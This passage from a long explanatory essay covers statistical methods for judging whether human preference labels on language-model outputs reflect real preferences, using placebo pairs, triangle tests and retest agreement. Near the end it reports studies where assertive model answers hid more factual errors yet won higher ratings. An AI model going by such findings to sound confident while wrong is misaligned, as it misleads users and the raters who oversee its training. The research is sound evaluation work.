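τ = −(z_A + z_B)/√2

These are the formulas in Christensen, Lee and Brockhoff's *R-companion* to the paper, with the direction reversed so that a positive d′ favors A. Applied to the two sets of answers above, they give:

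| Pair | A / no preference / B | z_A | z_B | d′ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 40 / 20 / 40 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Goldfish poems | 50 / 20 / 30 | 0 | −0.52 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

τ barely changed between the two pairs, so the raters were about equally ready to report a preference on both. Only the d′ of 0.37 is an effect of the poems, and it is small. Although 80% of raters expressed a preference, the average lead of one poem over the other is only about a third of the noise in a single impression.

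With 100 raters, the 95% confidence interval for that d′ runs from about 0.05 to 0.7. A developer would need about 155 raters for an 80% chance of showing that A is ahead at all.

Two groups can give the same share of "no preference" answers and still have different values of τ. In an example from the *R-companion*, 100 women split 20/20/60 between the first product, no preference and the second product, and 100 men split 10/20/70. Fitting the groups separately gives a τ of about 0.42 for the women and 0.54 for the men. A stronger average preference leaves fewer close calls, so it takes a higher threshold to produce the same 20%. The preference for the second product is about 0.77 among the women and 1.28 among the men, but the difference is not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.066). The same method could show whether two vendors' raters differ in what they like or only in how readily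 they report it.

In *A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test*, Bi, Lee and O'Mahony (2015) fit the model to real pairs and placebo pairs together, which helps to measure both response bias and the real difference. Their method works whether the same people or different people judge the two kinds of pairs.

The model uses one average d′, so its estimates can be wrong when raters are divided. Suppose τ is 0.36 for everyone, half the raters have a d′ of 2 in favor of couplets, and the other half have a d′ of 2 against. The expected split is 46/8/46. The simple model would estimate a d′ of 0 and a τ of about 0.14, as if the raters had become much readier to report a preference. The placebo pair reveals the error because the same raters' τ there is 0.36. *Paired Preference Tests* (Zhang, Halim and colleagues, 2016) addresses such divisions by using graded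 preferences for potato chips to estimate separate d′ values for segments of consumers.

Forms without a "no preference" option give no information about τ. If answer order is balanced, placebo pairs on these forms will split about 50/50 whether raters choose on a faint feeling or click at random. The placebo pairs can still show whether raters favor the first answer.

### Dropping people who fail the placebo pair

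A tester can instead use placebo pairs to decide whose answers to keep, excluding anyone who reports a preference between identical samples. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, describe this as the second use of placebo pairs, alongside providing a baseline. The method is appealing because everyone who remains has reported no preference at least once, but Xia, Rivera-Quintero and colleagues (2014), in *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, report that it tends to leave only about 20–35% of the sample. A developer who needs 155 raters would therefore have to recruit about 440 to 775.

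The raters who pass the screening may not be better raters either. If everyone has a τ of 0.36, each person has a 20% chance of passing a placebo pair. Those who pass were lucky, and 80% of them would fail a second placebo pair. If people differ in τ, those who need a strong feeling before they report a preference are more likely to pass. They may be more cautious without being better at telling two products apart.

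Changing the test can keep more participants in the study. Sung and colleagues lost fewer participants when some of the response options were about buying instead of liking, and they confirmed this with chips, milk and orange juice. Xia and colleagues got 80–90% of participants to pass by using unusual instructions and questions that reversed the demand characteristics.

However, instructions that make people comfortable saying "no preference" could also hide real but slight preferences. For 85% of raters to pass a placebo pair through caution alone, τ would have to be about 2. The poems that split 50/20/30 would then split about 12/84/4, and the developer would need about 225 raters instead of 155 to show that A was ahead. Xia and colleagues' instructions may work differently, for example by making people pay more attention. Still, a developer who only wants a baseline can keep all the raters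 and subtract the effect of the placebo.

### Placebo pairs made of text

All of this works only if raters don't recognize that the samples are identical, but they can spot a copied text, as they did in the study by Qiu and colleagues. A developer who used two copies of a poem as a placebo might find that nearly everyone ticks "no preference", and wrongly conclude that raters do the same whenever they don't care how two texts differ.

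Two answers from the same model to the same prompt make a more realistic placebo. If the developer randomly decides which answer to call A, A and B should win about equally often over many prompts. But the answers differ, so some reported preferences will be genuine. The share of raters who report a preference is therefore an upper limit on the share who report a false one, and the estimate of τ will be too low for the same reason as in the divided group. Two summaries with the same facts in different words have the same weakness, since a rater may genuinely prefer one wording.

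### Asking the same question twice

Repeating the test can also help detect empty answers. *Measuring Simple Preferences (1985)*, a working paper on product testing, compares two single-session formats that each require eight samples. In one, each person makes four paired comparisons of the same two products. In the other, each person does two triangle tests and one paired comparison. A guesser would pick the same product in all four pairs one time in eight, and would pass both triangle tests one time in nine, so the formats are about equally good at catching guessers. The triangle format works better for people who can tell the products apart but barely prefer one, because they may look like guessers in the four pairs.

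*Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing* tried three designs on 100 consumers. The first presented a real pair and a placebo pair back to back, the second used three samples, two of them the same, and the third used four samples that formed two identical pairs. In the three-sample test, people tasted everything and then said whether they had a preference. Those who did answered a preference question, and those who didn't answered a discrimination question. The discrimination question separates people who notice no difference from people who notice one but have no preference.

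The simplest way to repeat a comparison of chatbot answers is to show a rater the same pair again later and record the retest agreement R, how often the rater makes the same choice both times. Suppose each rater has a fixed taste, always chooses the preferred answer when they detect the difference, and otherwise guesses. There are two ways to turn R into a detection rate q.

If detection varies from trial to trial, a rater detects the difference both times with probability q² and gives the same answer. In all other cases, at least one answer is a guess, so the two answers match half the time:

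R = q² + (1 − q²)/2 = ½(1 + q²)

If detection is a trait of the person, a share q of raters always detect the difference and always repeat their answer. The others guess twice and match half the time:

R = q + (1 − q)/2 = ½(1 + q)

An R of 68% therefore means a q of 0.60 in the first case and 0.36 in the second. Asking a third time wouldn't show which case is right, since all three answers would match 52% of the time in both. Asking four times would give a match rate of 41% in the first case and 44% in the second, but a developer would need more than 2,000 pairs to distinguish those rates reliably.

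The 68% figure comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users. Participants compared two answers to a query from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to some of their stored memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Same side on repeat | R | q if detection varies by trial | q if it is a trait |
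|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 0.60 | 0.36 |

These numbers are very uncertain. If the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the overall R would run from about 56% to 78%, but they come from only ten people, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. If people had guessed on all 29 "slightly better" pairs, they would still have matched on 17 or more about 23% of the time. The gap between "slightly" and "much" is in the expected direction but isn't statistically significant. The researchers nevertheless considered the "slightly better" answers too inconsistent and kept only the 291 clear preferences for their reward model.

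The form also had an "about the same" option, which the formulas leave out. Each of the 75 first answers favored one side, so a switch to "about the same" presumably counted as disagreement. In the study's main data, 18% of answers were "about the same". If raters who couldn't tell the answers apart chose that option equally often on the repeat, they would match their first answer only 41% of the time. The trait version of q would then be about 0.46 instead of 0.36.

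Even a precise R would not show that the missing agreement came from raters missing differences. The researchers had used a language model to select pairs that differed substantially because of the memories, so raters probably noticed something in most of them. A rater who always detects the difference but prefers A only 80% of the time also has a retest agreement of 68%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A rater who sees the difference clearly but doesn't care about it will answer like someone guessing. Retest agreement therefore depends on both detection and settled preference, and the developer needs a discrimination test to separate them.

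Developers should also swap the positions of the two answers in half of the repeats. A rater who always clicks the left-hand answer agrees with themselves 100% of the time if the order stays the same. If half of the repeats are swapped, their self-agreement falls to 50%, the same as for random clicking.

### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers have studied empty answers since at least 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart did so almost at random. He called such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues apply this idea to AI training, arguing that developers should check whether people's answers are preferences at all before asking how to combine them.

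Ghafouri and colleagues draw their evidence from two existing datasets in which people used a 100-point scale to score chatbot responses (PRISM) or how harmful a prompt was (PluriHarms). They paired similar prompts scored by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. But an appendix reports that 24,138 of 43,933 PRISM pairs (55%) were inconsistent at the same similarity threshold, so it is unclear from the paper how common the problem is.

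Nor is every such pair a sign of a missing opinion. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had the same response to the same prompt, and in 44 of those the response also came from the same model. The researchers sorted these 44 exact repeats into four types:

| Type | What lies behind the answer | Example of one person's scores | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
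| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A failure of the task, such as confusion or careless reading | A response that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not a settled one | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

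The 57% share of non-attitudes applies only to the 44 cases, not to preference labels in general. The researchers chose these cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, and they note that this sample can't show how common each type is among consistent answers. They also classified the cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, which largely explains why all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes. Someone who gives a greeting 10 points one day and 100 the next may have no opinion, but may also have been careless or used the scale differently.

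Scores are also less stable than the choices they imply. Suppose a rater scores two poems 80 and 60 today, and 60 and 40 next week. Both scores would count as inconsistent because they moved by 20 points, yet the rater prefers the same poem each time. The 44 repeats are therefore a reason for caution about preference labels, but they don't show how often such labels would change.

In PluriHarms, nobody scored the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared scores on seven pairs of similar prompts. One researcher judged three of the pairs to be equivalent in meaning and chose the more harmful prompt in each of the other four. In 16.7% of the judgments of the equivalent pairs, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, one person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. But raters as a group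 scored the first request about 15 points higher than the second, so they may have seen a difference in meaning that the researcher didn't. In 7.9% of the judgments of the other four pairs, people rated the supposedly less harmful prompt as clearly more harmful.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that leaving out inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency here, they grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variance of each person's scores within a theme by the variance expected for a random set of that person's scores. People with below-average ratios gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the others. The researchers then simulated panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts,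 and panels of the less consistent half did so on 11.

However, the ratio doesn't involve repeats, and it can penalize raters for making fine distinctions. Suppose five prompts about animal cruelty range from mild to graphic. One rater gives all five a score of 95, and another gives them 30, 50, 70, 85 and 95. If their other scores vary equally, the second rater has the higher inconsistency ratio. Leaving out raters like the second would raise the average harm score and reverse some verdicts even if everyone had firm opinions. The result does show that the choice of raters matters a great deal when panels are small. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering by this ratio would produce a better reward model.

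One objection they answer is that better statistical models could absorb the noise, for instance by giving each rater a separate noise level. They reply that the four types need different treatments and that the errors lean toward lower harm scores. This reply is strongest for constructed preferences, where a developer can reword the question. For non-attitudes the two approaches are similar, because a model that assigns a rater a high noise level also gives their answers little weight.

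Ghafouri and colleagues also answer the objection that inconsistent raters were not paying attention, noting that people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too and that inconsistency varied with the content and wording. Carelessness therefore probably doesn't explain all of the inconsistency, though it could plausibly explain the greeting with scores of 10, 50 and 100. They concede more to critics who doubt that the problem is widespread or harms finished models, and agree that larger studies are needed. They also accept that human feedback may matter less if developers rely more on tasks with checkable answers, but point out that safety training and personalization still depend on it.

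They recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, five people rate 2,000 items each at $0.50 per rating, so repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Each person then has 100 repeats, enough to estimate a retest agreement of 68% to within about 9 percentage points. Their suggested minimum of 15 to 20 repeats would leave a margin of error of about 20 points, which is precise enough to catch some raters who answer at random but not to compare two ordinary raters.

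## Estimating preference among raters who can tell

Suppose 90 raters each choose the better of two goldfish poems, A in couplets and B with irregular rhyme. Each rater then takes a triangle test on three new poems and picks the one that rhymes differently from the other two. Because the same people did both tasks, the developer can combine the results:

| Triangle test | Prefer A | Prefer B | Total |
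|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 34 | 16 | 50 |
| Wrong | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| All | 54 | 36 | 90 |

Across all raters, A gets 60% of the choices. To find θ, A's share among raters who detect the difference, the developer has to remove the guessers' choices. Guessers get a triangle test wrong two times in three, so 40 wrong answers imply about 60 guessers, of whom about 20 were right by luck. The other correct answers, roughly 30, came from raters who heard the rhyme.

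The lucky guessers had no reason to favor either poem, so they should have split about 10 to 10. Subtracting 10 from each side of the 34–16 split leaves 24 detectors who prefer A and 6 who prefer B, so 80% of detectors prefer A.

If c raters pass the triangle test, a of those prefer A, and w raters fail, then

θ = (a − w/4) / (c − w/2)

The denominator estimates the number of detectors, and the numerator estimates how many of them prefer A. Here the estimate of θ is (34 − 10) / (50 − 20) = 0.8. This is consistent with the mixture formula, which predicts that 60% of all labels will favor A when the detection rate is one third and θ is 0.8.

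The 40 raters who failed also provide a check on the method. If they were guessing, they should have split evenly between the poems, and they did. A split of 28 to 12 would have suggested that many of them were responding to something, perhaps the rhyme or a joke that only one poem contains. With a single pair, the developer couldn't tell which, so a real study should use many pairs that differ in rhyme and vary in everything else.

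### How certain is the 80%?

The estimate rests on about 30 people, and the developer doesn't know which 30. The 95% confidence interval for θ runs from about 57% to 100%, so the data are consistent even with every rater who can tell preferring A. If 23 raters had detected the difference and all preferred A, the developer would expect about 34 correct raters who prefer A, 11 correct raters who prefer B, and 45 wrong answers. The actual counts were 34, 16 and 40, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

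Part of this uncertainty comes from the lucky guessers. The margin of error is roughly 23 points, but it would be about 14 points if the developer could identify the 30 detectors exactly.

A developer who only wants to know whether detectors lean toward A can skip the subtraction and test the 34–16 split directly, because lucky guessers would not create a lead for either poem. If detectors had no overall preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.5% of the time, compared with about 7% for the full 54–36 split. Leaving out the 40 raters who failed strengthens the evidence because they added noise without adding to A's lead.

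The estimate is also more precise because the same people did both tasks. If one group of 90 had taken the triangle test and another had supplied the labels, the same percentages would still give an estimate of 80%, but the lower end of the interval would fall to about 50%.

### Fifteen panels of vegetable tasters

Loustau, Lefer and Ducos (2022), in *Large sensory analysis of vegetables from conventional, organic and no-till practices*, used the same kind of subtraction on food. They ran 15 panels in southwestern France, each comparing one vegetable grown by two methods. In no-till, one of the methods, farmers loosen at most the top few centimeters of soil to plant. Consumers tasted three samples, picked the one they thought was different, and then said whether they preferred it or the other two. The researchers report 942 consumers, although the panel sizes they list add up to 915.

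Their model assumes that some people always detect the difference and the rest always guess. They estimate the most probable number of lucky guesses, in practice about half the number of wrong answers, and subtract it from the number of correct answers. They then remove the lucky guesses from the stated preferences, half from each side.

Ten of the 15 triangle tests were significant at the 5% level, but only four of the 15 preference tests were. These five panels show the range of results:

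| Vegetable | Methods compared | Correct answers | Estimated detectors | Their preferences, in the order listed | p-value, triangle | p-value, preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Krim tomato | No-till / conventional | 48 of 64 | 40 | 36 / 4 | Under 0.0001 | Under 0.0001 |
| Beetroot | No-till / organic | 24 of 47 | 13 | 1.5 / 11.5 | 0.009 | 0.032 |
| Rose de Berne tomato | Organic / conventional | 37 of 79 | 16 | 9.5 / 6.5 | 0.009 | 0.37 |
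| Zucchini | No-till / conventional | 35 of 85 | 10 | 10 / 0 | 0.08 | 0.044 |
| Pepper | Organic / conventional | 40 of 102 | 9 | 4.5 / 4.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

The Rose de Berne panel illustrates why the two tests should be used together. Some people could clearly taste a difference, but they didn't agree on which tomato was better.

The zucchini result shows how the method can mislead. The preference p-value matches a split of 23 to 12 among the 35 people who answered correctly. Subtracting 12.5 lucky guesses from each side leaves 10.5 and −0.5. A count can't be negative, so the researchers report 10 and 0. These numbers look like a unanimous preference, even though the triangle test had not shown that anyone on the panel could taste the difference.

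Loustau and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator is biased, and they cite earlier work showing that the bias becomes negligible above 20 observations. The lack of confidence intervals for the preferences in each panel, many of which rest on 10 or 15 estimated detectors, is a bigger weakness. Their preference p-values also match one-sided tests, which are appropriate only if the researcher predicts the winner in advance. Doubling them to allow for either winner leaves only the Black Krim panel significant. When Loustau and colleagues pooled the panels, people significantly preferred no-till to conventional vegetables, but most of that lead came from the Black Krim panel.

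### Telling lucky raters from able ones

A rater who passes one triangle test in the poem example has a 60% chance of being a detector, since about 30 of the 50 who passed were detectors. A second triangle test can improve those odds. Morrison's *Triangle Taste Tests* (1981) shows how to judge whether people who pass both tests are better than the rest at telling the samples apart. The answer depends on how many people get exactly one test right compared with how many get none right and, surprisingly, not on how many pass both.

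The reason is easiest to see in two extreme versions of the 90-rater panel, both of which average 56% correct:

| Panel | None right | One right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 always detect, 60 always guess | 26.7 | 26.7 | 36.7 |
| All 90 have the same 56% chance | 17.8 | 44.4 | 27.8 |

Guessers pass exactly one of the two tests as often as they pass neither. Perfect detectors always pass both, so adding more of them doesn't change the ratio of raters who pass exactly one to raters who pass neither. A ratio near 1 therefore suggests that the raters who failed a test were guessing, and about 82% of those who passed both are detectors. In the second panel the ratio is 2.5, and the raters who passed both tests are no better than those who passed neither.

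Morrison proposed using this information to weight people's votes in later preference tests. In the first panel, a developer could give no weight to raters who failed a triangle test, but in the second, the developer should count everyone's vote equally. If the raters are like the first panel, a second triangle test would also reduce the margin of error for θ from about 23 points to 17.

Another approach is to make lucky guesses rarer in a single test. *Taste Tests* (1989) proposes simple changes to discrimination and preference tests that do this at no extra cost. Two experiments suggested that the changes might make the tasks a little harder, but that the gain in reliability outweighed this.

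*Sensory testing* (Pridmore, 1971) describes a more demanding test that the household-goods company Reckitt & Colman used for smells. In one case, 30 people each smelled 12 jars, six with version A of an aftershave and six with version B, and sorted them into two groups of six. Sixteen people made at most one error per group. A guesser would do that only about 8% of the time, so probably only one of the 16 passed by luck, compared with 20 of the 50 who passed the triangle test on poems. Of the 16, nine preferred A, two preferred B and five had no preference.

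Pridmore called this a way to select an expert panel and run a preference test at the same time. It excludes people who have a cold or aren't trying that day, but they can still take part in later tests. The same approach could work for rhyme, since a rater can read 12 short poems, but sorting 12 long chatbot answers would take far more effort.

### Using repeated preferences instead

Researchers can estimate how many raters can tell two items apart, and which item those raters prefer, by asking the preference question twice, without a triangle test. Mark Moody, of the market research firm Burke, gives an example in which 250 people compare two oatmeal recipes twice. Ninety-seven choose A both times, 73 choose B both times, and 80 switch. If people who can't tell the recipes apart switch half the time, there must be about 160 of them, including 80 who repeated their choice by chance. Subtracting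 40 of those 80 from each consistent group leaves 57 people who prefer A and 33 who prefer B. By this estimate, 36% of the panel can tell the recipes apart, and 63% of those prefer A.

On the first tasting alone, A's lead of 137 to 113 wasn't significant at the 10% level. Among the 170 consistent people, the lead is still 24 but random variation is smaller, so the result is significant. Moody reports that in 119 tests of this kind, discarding people who switched revealed 13 significant differences that the simpler analysis would have missed. Moody frequently found that 60–80% of people couldn't tell the products apart, so firms often need the extra sensitivity.

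This estimate depends on whether detection is a fixed trait or varies between tastings. The oatmeal panel has a retest agreement of 68%. Under the retest formulas from the placebo discussion, if detection is fixed, q is 0.36, as Moody calculates, and A's share among detectors is 63%. If it varies, q is 0.60 and A's share is about 58%. Moody also points out that someone with no real preference may choose the other product the second time to even things up. In that case, doubling the number who switched overstates how many people can't tell the products apart.

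Buchanan and Morrison's *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985) compared formats for estimating both whether people can tell products apart and which they prefer. It found that, for most products, four paired comparisons estimated preference better than two triangle tests plus one paired comparison. At best, the four pairs were four times as efficient for the same number of people, partly because each person states a preference four times instead of once. But the triangle format was always better at estimating how many people can tell the products apart and how much people vary in that ability. A developer's choice of format should therefore depend on whether preference or the ability to tell products apart is more important to estimate.

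Either way, the panels have to be large. Buchanan and Morrison calculated that estimating preference to within 5 points takes at least 400 people, and that the number rises quickly as fewer people can tell the products apart. With the one-triangle design and the detection rate in the poem example, a developer would need about 1,900 raters. Buchanan and Morrison concluded that many advertising claims based on taste tests relied on too few people. Their calculations assume that everyone has a consistent preference, however weak, and that each person's chance of detecting the difference stays the same across trials.

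Preference questions can be a sensitive test of discrimination if people's preferences are consistent. *Measurement of Discrimination Ability in Taste Tests* (Buchanan, Givon and Goldman, 1987) compared triangle tests, repeated paired comparisons and preference rankings. People showed the greatest ability to tell products apart in repeated paired comparisons and the least in preference rankings. Scores on triangle tests and repeated paired comparisons were significantly correlated, which suggests that the two tasks measure at least partly the same ability.

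Buchanan and Henderson (1992), in *Assessing the Bias of Preference, Detection, and Identification Measures of Discrimination Ability*, compared three questions about a pair of products: which one people prefer, which one is Brand X, and whether the two are the same or different. They describe biases in each task that can affect how well people appear to discriminate between the products. For example, a person might taste a clear difference between two colas but misidentify Brand X every time. A tester who counted only correct identifications would conclude that this person could not tell the colas apart, even though their answers were perfectly consistent.

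### Failing the triangle test with a real preference

The 80% estimate for the poems assumes that detectors always pass the triangle test. Research on drinking water shows why they might not. When people tasted two samples of distilled water and one of tap water, they chose the tap water as their favorite more consistently than they picked it as the odd one out. Some researchers concluded that people are more sensitive when they judge what they like.

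Geelhoed, MacRae and Ennis (1994) offer a better explanation in *Preference gives more consistent judgments than oddity*. Choosing a favorite works like a 3-AFC test, which is easier than a triangle test at the same d′. When they changed the preference task to have the same decision structure as the triangle test, its advantage disappeared. A model in which everyone had the same d′ and 25% preferred distilled water fit all the data very well.

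A second possible explanation for the poem results is that all 90 raters have the same d′. Getting 50 of 90 triangles right would then imply a d′ of about 1.75, and raters with that d′ would correctly perceive which of two poems rhymes more regularly about 89% of the time. If they then chose the one they liked, the 60% share for A would mean that about 63% of raters prefer couplets, well below 80%.

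The developer can test these explanations by looking at the raters who failed the triangle test. If they were guessers, about half should choose A, but if they had the same d′ as everyone else and were merely unlucky, they should choose A about as often as the raters who passed. In the example, 50% of those who failed chose A, compared with 68% of those who passed. This favors the explanation that they were guessers, but a gap that large would arise about 8% of the time if the groups didn't differ. The developer should report both estimates or collect more data, and shouldn't treat a failed triangle test as proof that a rater has no preference.

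### Bias against the odd sample

In the poem example, raters state their preference before the triangle test. The order matters because people who taste two samples of one product and one of another tend to be biased against the odd one. In *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference tests*, Yoon, Kim and Lee (2020) tested this on 256 consumers with pairs of orange juices that were easy to confuse, so people should have had almost no preference. The bias appeared in every three-sample design they tried. They concluded that testers should not rely on a three-sample preference test without repeating it.

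Pridmore had found a less consistent pattern decades earlier. When a test contained unequal numbers of the two products, preferences sometimes shifted toward the product with more samples and sometimes toward the one with fewer. Pridmore therefore recommended using equal numbers, as in the test with 12 jars.

Making each product the odd sample equally often keeps the bias from favoring A or B, but doesn't remove it. Suppose 80% of detectors prefer A, but one detector in five ignores their taste and rejects the odd sample. A's measured share will be 64% if A is always the odd sample, 84% if B always is, and 74% if each is odd half the time.

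Loustau and colleagues randomized the arrangement of the vegetables, so the bias probably made preferences look weaker without favoring one farming method. But their question asked people to compare the sample they had picked as the odd one with the other two. Anyone who wrongly picked one of the two matching samples was comparing it with a mixed pair, so their answer doesn't show which vegetable they preferred. The researchers could therefore use preferences only from people who picked correctly, and had no equivalent of the check that raters who fail the test provide in the poem example.

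*Duo-Trio Difference-Preference Test with Two Replications* (2015) uses the bias to detect answers that don't reflect a real preference. In each round, a person tries a reference and two other samples, says which one matches the reference, and states a preference. The tester runs two rounds, using each product as the reference once. If someone's preference changes with the reference, the tester counts it as no preference.

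In a trial of fermented milk with 208 consumers, people tended to prefer the sample they thought matched the first reference. Discounting the changed answers removed this bias. Asking about preference didn't make people worse at telling the products apart, and they did better when the reference was the product they preferred. However, the method identifies answers that don't reflect a real preference only when this bias causes them. Someone who chose at random would give the same answer twice half the time, and the tester would count that as a preference.

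The tetradic test serves two samples of each product, so no sample is the odd one out. In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, 90 consumers took this test, a three-sample test and a placebo test. The products were fruit drinks with 7% or 8% sugar and chips with different amounts of salt.

The saltier chips and sweeter drink won in all three tests, but individual answers were much less stable. Even people who were consistent within one test often changed their preference in another. The follow-up discrimination question showed that only some of those who reported no preference could tell the products apart. The researchers recommended combining results across people when differences are small. This is a reason to be cautious about using one short test to decide whose labels of model outputs to keep.

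### Whose preference does the estimate describe?

Removing the guessers changes whose preferences the developer is measuring. The 80% for A describes about 30 of the 90 raters. The other 60 might have the same taste, and then 72 of the 90 would prefer couplets if everyone heard the rhyme. But if the 60 are casual readers who would split evenly, 54 of the 90 would prefer couplets, or 60%, the same as in the raw labels. The developer can't tell which case is true from this data because the labels from the 60 don't reflect their taste in rhyme.

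Raters who detect a difference may well be unusual. Frequent poetry readers, for example, are probably better at hearing irregular rhyme and may also be more likely to find couplets dull. In that case, the estimate would understate how much the wider public would like the couplets if someone pointed them out. To check, a developer could explain the difference to the raters who missed it and ask for their preference again, although an explanation that made one poem sound more skillful could influence their answers.

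Which group matters depends on the decision. A developer choosing a poem for users who read as casually as these raters can expect about two thirds of them not to notice the rhyme. A developer making a tool for poets has more reason to care about the 80%. Reporting q alongside θ shows how many people the preference applies to.

### Has anyone done this with model outputs?

Searches on December 6, 2026 found no published study in which the same raters completed a triangle or ABX test and also gave preference judgments on language-model outputs. Ghafouri and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the field had not yet developed tools to assess how far a given label reflects a stable preference.

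The closest studies ask people both which text a machine wrote and which text they prefer. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), annotators generally preferred human writing when they could clearly identify it, but otherwise tended to prefer machine text. One Russian annotator identified the source of every news text correctly and favored the human-written ones, while two others with middling accuracy favored the machine-written ones.

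Identifying the author can itself change a rater's preference, so this may not be the same pattern as in the poem example, where people who can tell have a different preference from people who can't. The researchers suggest that people who recognize human writing favor it out of a social or psychological bias toward their peers. A triangle test on rhyme would avoid this, because a rater can pick the odd poem without forming a view about who wrote it.

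Preference can also influence identification. Participants in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) saw pairs of texts and said which one a human had written and which was easier to read. They found the human text more readable only about 30% of the time, yet they tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. Someone who always followed that rule would identify the human text in about 30% of pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. Such a score would show that the person could tell the texts apart but had the labels backwards.

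Two studies from September 2026 also collected both kinds of judgment. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, 100 annotators compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. They judged one set of AI answers less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred them in 60.4%. The researchers caution that asking both questions on the same screen may have influenced the answers. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, admissions officers rated essays for quality and for how likely they were to be AI-written. Most could distinguish AI essays from human ones, though imperfectly. Neither study used the judgments of human-likeness or AI authorship to correct the preferences or quality ratings for guessing.

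Other researchers infer discrimination without testing it. *TextSeal* (2026) examines whether a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as AI-generated, affects the quality of a model's answers. Annotators could prefer the watermarked answer or the ordinary one, or rate both as good or both as bad. The paper treats these ties as direct evidence that annotators couldn't distinguish the answers, but a rater can notice several differences between two answers and still call both good. The ties are reasonable evidence that the watermark didn't make the answers noticeably worse, which is probably what the developer most wants to know. Showing that people can't perceive the watermark would require a discrimination test.

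*Compare without Despair* (2024) uses a computed score for how easy it should be to tell two models' outputs apart. The researchers chose pairs of models with low, medium and high scores and asked 30 raters which summaries they preferred, with "no preference" as an option. They did not test whether the raters could tell the summaries apart. Adding a triangle test to a study like this would be fairly simple, since the researchers already had several summaries from each model for the same source text.

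## When raters prefer an output whose flaw they miss

Suppose raters compare two summaries of the article about Mill Street Bridge. One is cautious and accurate. The other sounds confident but says the bridge will close for fourteen weeks instead of eleven. A rater can notice the difference in tone every time and never notice the mistake, because the ability to tell outputs apart depends on the attribute. The same rater might have a d′ of 3 for tone and 0 for accuracy.

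The usual checks on label quality don't catch this. Suppose nine in ten raters prefer confident summaries, one in ten prefers cautious ones, and all of them always notice the tone but miss the error. Each rater gives the same answer on a repeat, so retest agreement is 100%. Two different raters agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). But if the confident summary contains the error in half of the pairs, raters choose the accurate summary half the time, no better than chance. A filter that drops pairs with large disagreements, like NVIDIA's, would keep most of these labels.

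### Confident wording and missed errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested how tone affects raters. They had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and used hidden instructions to make some answers assertive and others cautious. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers for quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers were. The researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates.

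| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' rate was 57% of the researchers' rate for cautious answers but only 9% for assertive ones, even though they were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. More assertive answers also tended to get higher quality scores (correlation 0.68), although good answers may simply sound more assertive.

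The researchers' percentages rest on about 60 answers per row. They are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so it is uncertain whether the assertive answers contained more errors. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to be chance, but the researchers were not neutral judges of their own hypothesis. Different people marked the errors and scored the quality, so we can't tell whether the raters who missed an error were the ones who liked the answer.

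More recent studies have measured how often people choose the more accurate of two answers. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Findeis, Weers and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write pairs of long factual answers, then planted errors in one answer from each pair. Three annotators called 18% of the pairs ties and chose the answer without planted errors in 77% of the rest. If annotators who missed the errors were equally likely to choose either answer, they detected the errors in about 54% of the comparisons they didn't call ties. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators called 39 of 96 comparisons ties and agreed with an AI judge of correctness in 41 of the other 57 (72%).

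In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied on surface cues such as length and the number of references. Fluency and apparent completeness let errors go unnoticed, and evaluators sometimes rewarded outputs for these same qualities.

### Training on approval

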